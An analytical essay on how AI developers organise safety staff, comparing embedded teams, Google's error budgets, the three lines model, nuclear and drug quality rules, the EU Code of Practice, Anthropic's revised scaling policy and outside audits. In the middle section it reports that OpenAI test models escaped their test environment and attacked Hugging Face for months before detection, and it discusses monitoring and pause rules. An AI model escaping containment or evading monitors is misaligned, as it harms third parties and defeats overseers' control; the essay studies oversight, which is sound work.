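A month later, journalists and OpenAI disagreed about how far the integration had gone. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams, with senior staff taking charge of areas such as biology and cybersecurity. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which draws on that report, quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying the restructuring would bring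 "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

OpenAI denied that it had disbanded its preparedness team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) includes a correction and an apology, and reports that the only change was the removal of Dylan Scandinaro as the team's head. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW added the denial to its article.

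In both accounts, the work continues under a different senior person in each area of risk, and Scandinaro, who stayed at OpenAI, no longer runs all of it. The accounts differ on whether those leaders still form a team. If they sit in separate groups, as the Financial Times reported, it is unclear who would notice a model that is moderately worrying in two areas and very worrying in combination. By OpenAI's account, Jain would notice, and her manager runs both research and safety.

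### The objection about who rates safety staff

Critics of embedding object that the manager who rates safety staff is also responsible for the launch date. A tester who asks for three more weeks is asking the person who writes her annual review to miss a target, and she can see the risk to her review even if he never threatens her. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that critics of the July change argue a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product.

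The objection only partly applies to OpenAI. Brockman leads the product teams, so Chen and Glaese might not set launch dates themselves. But research leaders are responsible for finishing models on time, and safety work can delay those models.

The merger also gives Glaese an interrole conflict, much like the one Jared Kaplan took on at Anthropic. Her staff benefit because they can ask one person which demand comes first. The drawback is that she can settle disputes alone without anyone above her learning of them.

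In Chen's statement, OpenAI argues that safety staff gain influence over decisions throughout development. On this view, a say in many small training choices is worth more than an objection in the last week. Defenders can add that the research line does not have the final word on a release, because Altman and the foundation's committee rank above it. This is fair as far as formal mandates go, but Altman and the committee depend heavily on test results that reach them through the research line.

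The best evidence for the defenders is that OpenAI slowed down soon after the reorganisation. Models it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. On 18 August its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. It had also extended its monitoring, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. An organisation in which research always outranked safety would be unlikely to accept these delays and the extra computing.

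Even so, these pauses are weak evidence about embedded staff. They followed a public incident, while members of Congress were demanding answers, and TNW noted that OpenAI had not said who decided to slow down. A tester with a private concern would not have that public pressure behind her.

The incident also counts against the idea that people close to the work will see trouble early. TNW reports that the breakout lasted months before anyone caught it. OpenAI had mainly monitored the runs it considered riskiest and had not covered every run that used tools. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asked why OpenAI had not used the models with strong hacking abilities that it had discussed in February to check its own sandbox, the sealed environment for tests. Brockman replied that the sandbox existed and that earlier models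 would have found much less. He described the later improvement as a cultural change, with teams working "very tightly in a loop", which again supports integration, although the change came after the failure.

### Error budgets

Google has a way to reduce this kind of conflict that doesn't depend on a manager's goodwill. Its site reliability engineers, who keep services such as Search running, have long disagreed with product developers. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that the company judges developers largely on how quickly they ship and reliability engineers on how rarely the service fails, so developers want frequent releases and reliability engineers have reason to resist them. The outcome may depend on who negotiates better.

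The solution is to agree on a tolerable amount of failure before anyone argues about a particular release. Product managers set a target for availability, and a monitoring system measures the service's actual availability. The gap between the target and 100% availability is the error budget. Developers may release new versions until the budget is used up.

For example, an uptime target of 99.9% over 30 days permits 43.2 minutes of downtime, which is 0.1% of the 43,200 minutes in that period. An outage of 25 minutes on day 4 leaves 18.2 minutes, so releases continue. A second outage of 20 minutes on day 18 brings the total to 45 minutes, which is 1.8 minutes over the budget, so releases stop.

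How long releases stop depends on the window. Google Cloud (2018) argues against fixed calendar months, because a team that exceeds its error budget on day 1 loses the whole month, while one that does so on day 28 may lose nothing. With a rolling window, which always covers the latest 30 days, the first outage in the example drops out on day 34. The total falls to 20 minutes, and releases restart after a 16-day freeze. Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes, since some part of a worldwide service is nearly always up.

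When little of the budget remains, developers ask for more testing themselves, because another outage would stall their launch. Reliability engineers no longer have to be the ones who say no, and both groups watch the same number. This removes much of the intersender conflict for the staff involved.

An error budget moves some of the conflict over launches elsewhere. Product managers set the reliability target, and a team that is having trouble launching features can choose to loosen it. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) exempts security fixes and the most urgent repairs from a freeze, and sends disagreements about the calculation to the chief technology officer. Google also acknowledges that the method works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop launches. An error budget therefore lets staff use blocking power with less friction, but a company still has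 to grant someone that power.

### Why the method fits severe harms badly

Google can budget for outages because they are frequent, small and visible within minutes. A catastrophe caused by an AI model would be none of these. The developer would count zero catastrophes until the first one happened, and by then the budget would be useless. Suppose a developer has made 20 releases without a catastrophe, and that each carried the same independent risk. At the usual 95% confidence level, this record is still compatible with a risk of about 14% per release, because a developer facing that risk would have about a 5% chance of 20 clean releases in a row. To bring that upper limit down to one in a thousand, the developer would need nearly 3,000 releases without a catastrophe.

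A freeze would also do less good at an AI developer than at an online service. According to Thurgood's policy, changes to a service cause roughly 70% of outages, so halting changes removes their main cause, and old outages can safely drop out of the total after a month. Holding back the next model does not recover stolen weights, or instructions that the last model gave to someone building a weapon. Google itself treats grave failures differently from minor ones. If a contacts app fails to show some profile pictures, engineers can fix it in the ordinary way, but if it shows one user's private contacts to another, Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down.

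A developer could instead count warning signs, such as successful attacks on its filters or attempts by a model to leave its test environment. These are common enough to measure, and xAI's limit of one answer in twenty restricted requests works somewhat like this. But the two sides would argue about which events to count and how severe each one is. A low total might also mean that the monitoring had missed some events, whereas an outage is hard to overlook. The count is useful as one input to a judgement, but a developer that treated a total below the limit as permission to release would be trusting it too far.

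Settling the stopping rule before anyone knows which launch it will delay is the part that carries over best. Safety frameworks already try to do this. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes OpenAI's commitment to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified suitable safeguards. But nothing measures that level as automatically as a monitor measures downtime. OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached it, and on 7 August it determined only that its Astra model "may" have done so for cybersecurity.

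OpenAI's new monitoring has a rule closer to Google's. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so the tester doesn't have to prove that harm is coming. The rule applies to running models, mainly in training and testing, and doesn't give anyone the power to hold a launch. It also relies on research staff to help judge whether the alarm is false, even though their own run may have to stop.

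## The case for a separate safety function with blocking power

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, researchers help judge whether an alarm is false, even though a real one could stop their own training run. Supporters of a separate safety function think a company should not rely on people in that position. They want safety staff to have blocking power and to report to someone other than the managers who build and sell the model.

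### The premises of the argument

The argument starts from the claim that people who need a release by a certain date tend to judge its risks leniently. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) applies this to the tests that developers run while a model is in training. The same people often build and test the model, and because they have strong incentives to ship quickly, they may play down a worrying result without realising it. Schuett sees the same danger in how companies apply their safety frameworks. A pause would cost a developer a great deal, so the people involved have reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate, and they may comply with the framework only superficially.

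Supporters also agree with critics of embedding that whoever controls people's pay and promotion shapes their judgement, even without giving orders. If they are right, withholding launch dates from testers could remove deadline pressure but would not be enough while the testers stayed in the research team.

On their own, these claims support moving the testers but not giving them blocking power. A tester who no longer depends on the research head could write a frank report, and the product head could read it and launch anyway. Supporters of blocking power must therefore also believe that managers under pressure will sometimes ignore a sound warning if they are free to.

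These are all empirical claims, and they may be true of some companies but not others. Investigators made similar claims about NASA after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, and researchers have tested them in studies of banks and auditors.

The argument also rests on a value judgement about how much delay is worth accepting to prevent a disaster. Suppose, with invented figures, that a three-week delay would cost a developer $200 million, and that a dangerous model would do $40 billion of harm, $2 billion of it to the developer. If the delay would prevent the harm, society gains from waiting when the chance of harm is above 0.5% ($200 million divided by $40 billion), but the developer gains only when it is above 10%. At a risk of 3%, a manager who considers only the company's interests would launch, even though waiting would be better for society.

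A separate safety function may err in the opposite direction. Its staff would be blamed for a disaster but would not suffer from a delay, so they might block releases at risks far below 0.5%. This is a good reason to let someone more senior overrule them, as long as that person has to do it openly.

### What independence consists of

Independence has several parts, and a company can grant some of them without the others. An outsider could ask a developer about each one.

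| Part | What to ask | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Does any manager between the safety staff and the chief executive also run research or product? | That manager softens a finding before it reaches the people who decide |
| Appointment and removal | Who can appoint and dismiss the head of the function? | The chief executive replaces a head who refuses a release |
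| Budget and computing resources | Does the function have its own allocation, or does it ask research for each test? | Research keeps the chips for training, and the tests shrink |
| Pay | Who sets bonuses, and do they depend on launches? | Staff lose money when they find a problem |
| Access to models and data | Do staff get the final version, a version without safeguards, and the raw results? | They assess only what the builders choose to show them |
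| Time to test | Is there a minimum period between the final version and the release? | They approve a model they have barely tested |
| Direct access to the board | Can the head speak to directors without other executives present? | Directors hear only management's account |
| Blocking power | Does a release need the function's consent, and who can overrule a refusal? | Managers read the report and launch anyway |

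Anthropic and OpenAI each have some of these parts. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has blocking power but probably relies on managers for much of its information. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can apparently refuse a release, but the Responsible Scaling Policy does not protect the officer from dismissal.

Suppose the company in the invented example moves its testing lead out of the research department and has a chief risk officer set her pay. If the final version still reaches her on a Friday, and she still has to ask the research head for computing power, she is independent on the organisation chart but cannot do the tests. If the company instead gives her a veto but leaves her pay with the research head, she can stop the launch but would expect her pay to suffer for it.

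Access to models and time to test them are probably the first things to secure, because someone who has not tested a model properly has nothing to report and no good grounds to block it. For blocking power, the rules on removing the person who holds it matter most, since a refusal means little if the chief executive can replace whoever made it.

### The three lines model

Banks and many other large companies already build some of this separation into how they manage risk. In the three lines model, operating teams provide the product and manage its risks. Risk and compliance staff help them manage those risks, but also monitor and challenge how they do it. Internal auditors examine how well both groups do this, and report to the board of directors. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies this model to AI companies.

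Risk and compliance staff belong to management, but internal auditors do not. Non-executive directors work part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from the executives they are supposed to oversee. Internal audit gives them another source. The head of internal audit tells them how far they can trust the chief risk officer's account of how large the risks are.

Schuett proposes that the senior researcher leading a project at an AI developer be responsible for managing that project's risks, under an executive such as the chief scientific officer. A chief risk officer would lead the risk staff, who would work alongside the legal and compliance team. He suggests that companies generally avoid giving the risk staff's work to their existing technical safety, ethics and policy teams, which rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. Under this plan, many of today's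 safety staff would presumably stay where they are, and a new department would check their work.

In his later article, Schuett describes what internal auditors could do at an AI developer. They could ask why the company had not tested for certain abilities, sit in on discussions of test results to challenge optimistic interpretations, and hire outside attackers to test its security. They could interview staff and read documents to check whether the company follows its safety framework. An engineer whose research lead had threatened to fire her for speaking up could go to them, and they could take her concern to the board.

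When Schuett wrote these articles, large technology companies had internal auditors who mostly neglected the harm AI might do to society, and specialised AI developers appeared to have no internal auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) addresses practical questions he left open, including how to staff the function so that it is independent without exposing sensitive information, and how often to audit without creating too much friction.

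The model is popular, especially since regulators began to recommend it after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said that their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence concerns internal audit alone. For example, a small survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. Critics also argue that risk and compliance staff often work too closely with the people who make the profits and come to share their attitude to risk.

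In the three lines model, only senior management and the board have blocking power over the operating teams. Risk and compliance staff can challenge a decision but not block it, and Schuett counts legal and compliance staff as part of this group only if they have no power to decide. Internal auditors can delay a release only indirectly, by reporting a flaw that leads the board to order new tests. A company could therefore adopt the whole model and still give its safety staff only an advisory role.

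### Nuclear power and drug manufacturing

Two US regulations come closer to what supporters of blocking power want. The government issued one of them, the quality assurance rule for nuclear power plants, in 1970 and last amended it in March 2026. Quality assurance staff check that others have done safety-related work correctly. Criterion I of the rule, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50*, requires them to have enough authority and "organizational freedom" to identify problems, recommend solutions and verify that these are carried out. They must report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". Those in charge of quality assurance at each site must also have direct access to the managers they need to reach.

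The rule lets the company choose its own structure. The person who checks a design must not be the one who produced it, but both may work for the same organisation.

Criterion I does not include a general power to stop work. Criterion X covers hold points, which are stages that work may not pass without the consent of the plant owner's designated representative. The owner must mark these points in its documents, but the rule does not specify how many there should be or where.

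Formal independence did not prevent serious quality failures during the construction of some nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which enforces the rule, concluded in a study requested by Congress that the root cause was that some companies' managers failed or were unable to run a system for controlling the project. Some project teams had no experience building nuclear plants. A quality department can report these problems, but it can't manage the project itself.

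The NRC is also considering a looser version of the rule. In July 2026 it proposed an additional set of "streamlined" quality criteria, described in the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*. The American Public Power Association reports that plants could choose whether to use them. The agency expected to issue the final rule in December, according to Marlin's (2026) *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A*, a summary on a forum for nuclear workers.

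*Responsibilities of quality control unit*, a federal regulation published in the eCFR, requires drug manufacturers to give their quality staff a much plainer power. Every manufacturer must have a quality control unit with the authority to "approve or reject" components, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The unit also approves or rejects the procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality, so production managers cannot loosen a standard without its consent. It may review production records, and it must have adequate laboratories available. The company must put all of these responsibilities in writing.

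Inspectors check whether drug companies give their quality units authority over batches. FDAnews quotes a finding by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that someone outside the quality unit had released a batch of lidocaine cream, an anaesthetic, and had reviewed and approved its manufacturing and quality records. The company's written procedure had also left out the unit's authority to approve and reject batches.

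The nuclear rule covers independence in more detail than blocking power. The drug rule is more detailed about blocking power, and has no provision on who appoints the head of the quality unit, sets the staff's pay or can dismiss them.

Drug makers can perhaps manage with less protection for the quality unit because its decisions are usually narrower. The unit compares a batch with a specification it approved beforehand, and a rejection normally means losing one batch. An AI developer releases few models, each of which may account for much of its revenue, and test results often leave room for argument. A safety function with the same veto would have to use more discretion under heavier pressure, so it would probably need more of the protections that the drug rule leaves out.

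### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the nearest equivalent for AI developers. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the English text.

In Commitment 8, signatories promise to define who is responsible for severe risks at every level of the company. The Code divides the work much as the three lines model does. A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company handles risk. Executives who run research or products own the risks their work creates. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their risk management and assesses risks. Someone such as a head of internal audit gives the board or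 independent body assurance that the arrangements are adequate.

Under the Code's model arrangement, the executive who supports and monitors must not also be responsible for research or product development. Mia Glaese is responsible for both research and safety at OpenAI, so she could not fill this role. Anthropic would have the same difficulty if it gave the role to a Responsible Scaling Officer who was also its chief science officer. Either company may have chosen someone else. The model arrangement is optional. A company that follows it is presumed to have met the measure, but other companies can try to meet the measure in a different way.

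The Code requires that everyone with these responsibilities have appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. It also calls for a healthy risk culture. The signs it lists include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, enough independence for an unbiased assessment, anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and a ban on retaliation against people who report risks to the authorities.

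Under Commitment 4, a company may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. But the Code does not give anyone on the safety staff the power to make or veto that determination. A chief executive could make it against the chief risk officer's advice. The company would then have to explain to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models, how it decided to proceed and what access and resources its internal testers had.

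| Part of independence | Nuclear rule | Drug rule | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | To a level of management that ensures independence from cost and schedule | Not specified | Under an executive who does not run research or product, in the model arrangement |
| Appointment and removal | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Budget and computing resources | Not specified | Adequate laboratories | Appropriate staff, money and computing power |
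| Pay | Not specified | Not specified | Incentives, as an example of a healthy culture |
| Access | Checks, audits and inspections of the work | Production records | Information and knowledge |
| Time to test | Independence from schedule, but no minimum period | Not specified | Not in Commitment 8 |
| Access to the board | Direct access to the managers needed | Not specified | Through internal audit or its equivalent |
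| Blocking power | At hold points, where the owner has set them | Over every batch | No named person or team |

None of the three specifies who can dismiss the head of the function, although this may decide whether blocking power survives a serious dispute.

Most of the large Western developers have signed the Code. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused in July 2025 (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025), and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". None of the large Chinese developers is on the list.

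### Whether a separate unit would be slow, ignorant or ignored

Critics expect a separate unit to hold up work it does not understand. Schuett accepts that internal audit would add friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and he thinks auditors might have found flaws that took further weeks or months to fix. But he argues that such delays may be in the company's own interest. He points out that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This example is weak, because auditors who examine how a company manages severe risks might well have missed a factual error in a demo.

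Defenders' better reply is that a separate unit need not start late. The nuclear rule requires a quality programme at the "earliest practicable time". Safety staff could likewise work beside researchers from the start of training, while someone outside research sets the safety staff's pay. They would then see problems early, as embedded staff do, but they might hear less in private because researchers have more reason to be guarded with a colleague who can block their model.

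The objection that separate safety staff would know too little is harder to answer. Critics of the three lines model point out that risk staff may not realise that they see only what the operating teams show them. A right to inspect records helps a drug company's quality unit because drug makers have to document each batch, but researchers at an AI developer know many things about a model that they never write down. Too few people understand both AI and auditing. Schuett suggests that companies train some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing, which would take time.

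Defenders of a separate safety unit argue that blocking power would stop managers from ignoring it. If a release needs the unit's consent, managers have to deal with its objections. But managers can still put pressure on its staff, replace its head or go around it, as the company with the lidocaine cream did. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors too, even when the auditors report to the board.

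OpenAI's board had more formal power than any safety unit would, and in November 2023 it used that power to dismiss Sam Altman. He soon returned, and directors who had removed him resigned after criticism from inside the company and a public outcry. Schuett uses the episode to argue that boards need their own sources of information, since the directors reportedly felt Altman had withheld information from them. He admits that nobody can tell whether internal audit would have changed the outcome. A head of safety who blocked a popular launch could face similar opposition from colleagues, and would have much less authority to withstand it.

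Researchers may also take less care if they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. To prevent this, the EU Code keeps the heads of research and product responsible for the risks, and a company could base part of their pay on how well they manage those risks.

Even a well-protected safety function inside a company usually has the same chief executive as the teams it checks. If the testing lead moved out of research, her findings would no longer conflict with her own manager's launch, but the chief executive would still have to choose between the two departments, and he also needs the revenue. Her department could take the dispute to the board, but the directors have a duty to the company and may own shares in it.

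## The case for relying on outside checks

Even a well-protected safety team belongs to a company that needs revenue, so some people, from very different positions, conclude that no internal role is enough on its own and that outsiders must also see the evidence and judge it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, argues that a company's own stopping rules can distort its risk assessments. Alex Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, describes failing to change his employer's course from within and concludes that society can't count on principled insiders.

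### How a stopping rule can distort an assessment

Before version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic had committed to stronger safeguards whenever a model reached a capability threshold, and to a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Karnofsky had helped design this kind of policy in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. He later decided that it was seriously flawed because it gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, which would bring very expensive safeguards or a pause. GovAI, a research institute, lists this problem among the company's main justifications for version 3.0. Another is that a company that slowed down alone would let less careful competitors take the lead.

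A declaration would have had such serious consequences because the next safeguards were so demanding. As Karnofsky understood the old policy, Anthropic would have had to protect its model weights against state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought its models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to build such protection in that time without pausing, perhaps for years. Anthropic points to a RAND report that describes the highest security standard as "currently not possible".

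The evidence was also ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Because an assessor in this position can defend either answer, pressure can sway the assessment toward the one that is far less expensive for the company.

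Karnofsky reports that he felt very strong pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. This is rare first-hand testimony, because he advised on the policy and reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer. But he isn't a detached witness, because he works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and his testimony supports a change he had wanted for a year.

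A hypothetical calculation shows how the pressure can work without anyone lying. Suppose a manager considers only the company's interests, and the company will lose $1 billion if it treats a model as safe when the model has crossed the threshold. Declaring that the model has crossed the threshold also costs money, whether or not the declaration is correct. Declaring a crossing therefore benefits the company only if the probability of a crossing, multiplied by $1 billion, is greater than that cost.

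Before the tests, the testing lead thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. Each worrying result is three times as likely from a model that has crossed it as from one that hasn't, and the results are independent. One worrying result raises her estimate to 43%, two to 69%, three to 87% and four to 95%.

| Cost of declaring | Probability above which declaring pays | Worrying results needed |
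|---|---|---|
| $50 million, for extra safeguards | 5% | None |
| $250 million, for a short delay | 25% | One |
| $600 million, for a long pause | 60% | Two |
| $900 million, for a longer pause | 90% | Four |
| $1.2 billion, for an open-ended pause | None | No number is enough |

The model and the tests are the same in every row. As the price rises, the manager asks the testing lead for one more result before he will accept her conclusion, and he may sincerely believe he is being rigorous.

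Making the declaration less expensive is only one remedy. A government could also raise the cost of missing a crossing, for example through legal liability. If the company stood to lose $4 billion instead of $1 billion, the $600 million pause would be worth its cost at any probability above 15%, and the testing lead could justify it without any worrying results. Alternatively, outsiders who don't bear the cost of a pause could judge whether the model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky's argument therefore counts only against triggers that a company judges for itself.

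### What Anthropic offered instead of a pause

Anthropic mostly reduced the consequences of reporting an unwelcome finding. Under the old policy, staff had to show either that a model was below the threshold or that the safeguards met the required standard. A Risk Report only has to describe the risk, whatever it is, and the company can go ahead after an unwelcome finding if it explains why. Karnofsky expects staff to write more honestly when a finding doesn't automatically stop the company.

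Publication reduces the pressure against an honest finding but doesn't remove it, because a report that calls the risk high could still alarm customers, regulators and, since the share sale in November, investors.

The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding. Karnofsky trusts this method because of what he sees as the old policy's best result, the filters that stop Claude from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Building them was hard but achievable, and it needed work from many departments with other priorities. In his view, people did the work mainly because everyone knew the leadership had publicly backed the goal. He thinks the fear of embarrassment, or of a poor performance review, can have much the same effect without the threat of a pause.

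Outside review is the part of the plan that most directly concerns independence. In February, Anthropic promised to appoint reviewers who know AI safety research and have no major conflicts of interest, to show them a report with few or no deletions, and to let them publish their judgement. But it required this review only in certain circumstances. GovAI complained that in other cases Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". The company has since expanded the circumstances in which review is required.

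Karnofsky had two reasons for starting slowly. A reviewer who criticised the company unfairly would be hard to answer, because the company couldn't discuss the confidential details in public. Impartial reviewers were also hard to find. Many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviewing, so a reviewer from outside the company can still depend on it.

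### What critics think safety staff lost

Critics of version 3.0 reply that the threat of a pause gave the old policy its force. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz worries that without that threat the company will invest too little in precautions. He doubts that missing a roadmap goal would look bad enough to provide the same incentive. Karnofsky had complained that people treated the old commitments as unbreakable, and Mowshowitz answers that public anger at breaking them was the enforcement mechanism.

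The change affects what safety staff can cite in an argument. Under the old wording, a tester could tell a product head that the company had publicly promised not to launch without certain safeguards, and he had to get around that promise if he wanted to launch anyway. Under the new wording, she has to persuade him that the risk outweighs the benefits, and he may be the better debater. Chris Painter of METR, whom thezvi quotes, fears a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. A tester who objects at an arbitrary point in that rise has a weaker case than one who objects when a set limit is crossed.

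Karnofsky's experience suggests that a published report can also give staff an argument against weakening safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic published an account of its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. He recalls that when colleagues later wanted to loosen a filter or exempt a customer, someone would often object that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. This worked without a stopping rule, but only because the company expected outsiders to read the update and care about it.

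The old promise may also have been weaker than it looked. It contained an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without them. GovAI had doubted that the company would ever pause, so it worried less than others about the change. It still thinks dropping the commitment makes a release with unacceptable risks more likely, but on balance it prefers honesty about constraints to promises a company won't keep. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and is one of Anthropic's harshest critics, also called the old policy unworkable. He thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, and that people should hold the company to account for having made the promise.

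Later events have complicated both positions. Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever made a real sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. Karnofsky did not expect any leading company to slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Anthropic paused in November 2026 without any rule forcing it to, but the pause is too recent to count as extended. A tester who wanted to stop a release against the chief executive's wishes would still have no trigger to invoke.

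GovAI suggests a middle course in which Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or require board approval for any model above a certain level of capability. These commitments would be much less burdensome than a pause, so the company would have less reason to avoid the findings that trigger them.

### Alex Turner and the Pentagon contract

Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, acted well outside his formal duties. Early in 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to permit "all lawful use" of their models, which he thought left room for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk. Turner wanted Google to refuse as well. He organised a petition that about 250 colleagues signed and spent vacation days on a 25-page proposal with contract language and a system of oversight.

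Under the proposal, Google's chief scientist would appoint a review body to advise on contracts. It could delay a contract by at most ten days. Management could overrule it, but would have to disclose this in a yearly report to all AI employees, and could not dissolve it without notice. This publicity inside the company would have made the body awkward to ignore.

Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who passed it to senior policy staff. More junior colleagues reviewed it first, but the senior staff never answered him. A few weeks later Google signed a contract with the Pentagon. Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 one night, because the company had not announced it internally. By his account, the contract made no binding concession to the employees who had objected. He left Google on 9 June 2026 without another job.

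Google's position, according to Hassabis, is that it must work with governments if democratic values are to prevail. In February 2025 he co-wrote the announcement of new AI principles, which no longer ruled out weapons and surveillance. The company now weighs whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Hassabis later said that "nothing's changed about our principles", which Turner thinks cannot be true. Google also seems to have an ethics review that can stop some projects, since Turner credits it with ending a bid for a drone contract.

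Turner is the only source for what happened to the proposal, and he accepts that some legitimate complication may explain the silence. He faced person-role conflict, but nobody had given him the task of reviewing contracts. His case is therefore limited evidence of how Google DeepMind treats a tester who reports a dangerous result. It does show how weak an employee's position is without a formal mandate, because Google had no obligation to answer him and could sign before anyone did.

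Turner puts more weight on the conduct of people who did have leverage. Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner believes Dean could have stopped the contract by threatening to leave, and guesses that he never did. Dean did publicly support Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, and he had left Google by early August, though no public evidence connects his departure to the contract.

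Turner concludes that people with ethical motives do not reliably stand firm. He wants binding contracts, independent auditors, "review bodies that cannot be quietly dissolved" and eventually legislation. His own evidence suggests that it isn't enough for a check to come from outside the company. He asked prominent academics for help, and Stuart Russell, a well-known campaigner against autonomous weapons, promised a members' poll and a statement from the association he leads, but neither appeared. An outside auditor would be more useful than an outside sympathiser only if a contract or a law obliged the auditor to examine the matter and report.

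### Whether safety staff mainly lend cover

A harsher claim is that safety work inside AI developers mainly makes them look responsible. On this view, that appearance attracts recruits and calms legislators, while the company releases much the same models as it would without safety staff. Conscientious employees would then do more good by leaving.

Some of the evidence comes from the argument over version 3.0, which thezvi reproduces at length. Habryka holds that the old policy gave Anthropic's senior employees "social license" to work there. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, charged that Anthropic and its staff had used its commitments to dismiss critics and recruit people who cared about safety. He also thought they had used them to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to consider strict ones.

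Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, partly agreed. He thought staff had probably used the policy at times to dismiss critics, and he accepted that it had helped somewhat with recruitment, though less than talk of not pushing AI capabilities forward. He rejected the charge about regulation. He believed Anthropic wanted to show that such commitments worked so that legislators could turn them into law.

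The best reply to the claim about cover is that safety staff have changed things that outsiders can check. Anthropic says that it built its filters against chemical and biological weapons because of the policy, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. California, New York and the European Union have since made rules that require such policies. Anthropic has an interest in this account, but Mowshowitz, who thinks the company broke its promises, also credits the policy with somewhat stronger safeguards and with influence on the state laws.

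Outside checks also depend on the developer's own staff. An auditor who visits for a few weeks relies on the employees who built the tests, kept the records and know which results looked odd. If everyone who cared about safety resigned, the auditor would see only what the remaining managers chose to show.

This reply refutes the claim that safety work is only cover. It doesn't settle whether governments would have passed stricter laws if the companies had looked less responsible, which nobody can measure. Safety staff can improve both a model and the company's reputation, and that reputation may then protect a release the staff opposed. Outsiders can more easily notice this if they can read the staff's findings.

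### The White House accord

US companies have now promised some outside checks. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes four points on internal controls and independent audits. The companies are to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give the responsible staff enough power to keep models from breaking into other systems. They are also to arrange outside assessments and have an independent committee of each company's board review reports on the controls.

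The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump doubted that outsiders could easily examine such complex models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start.

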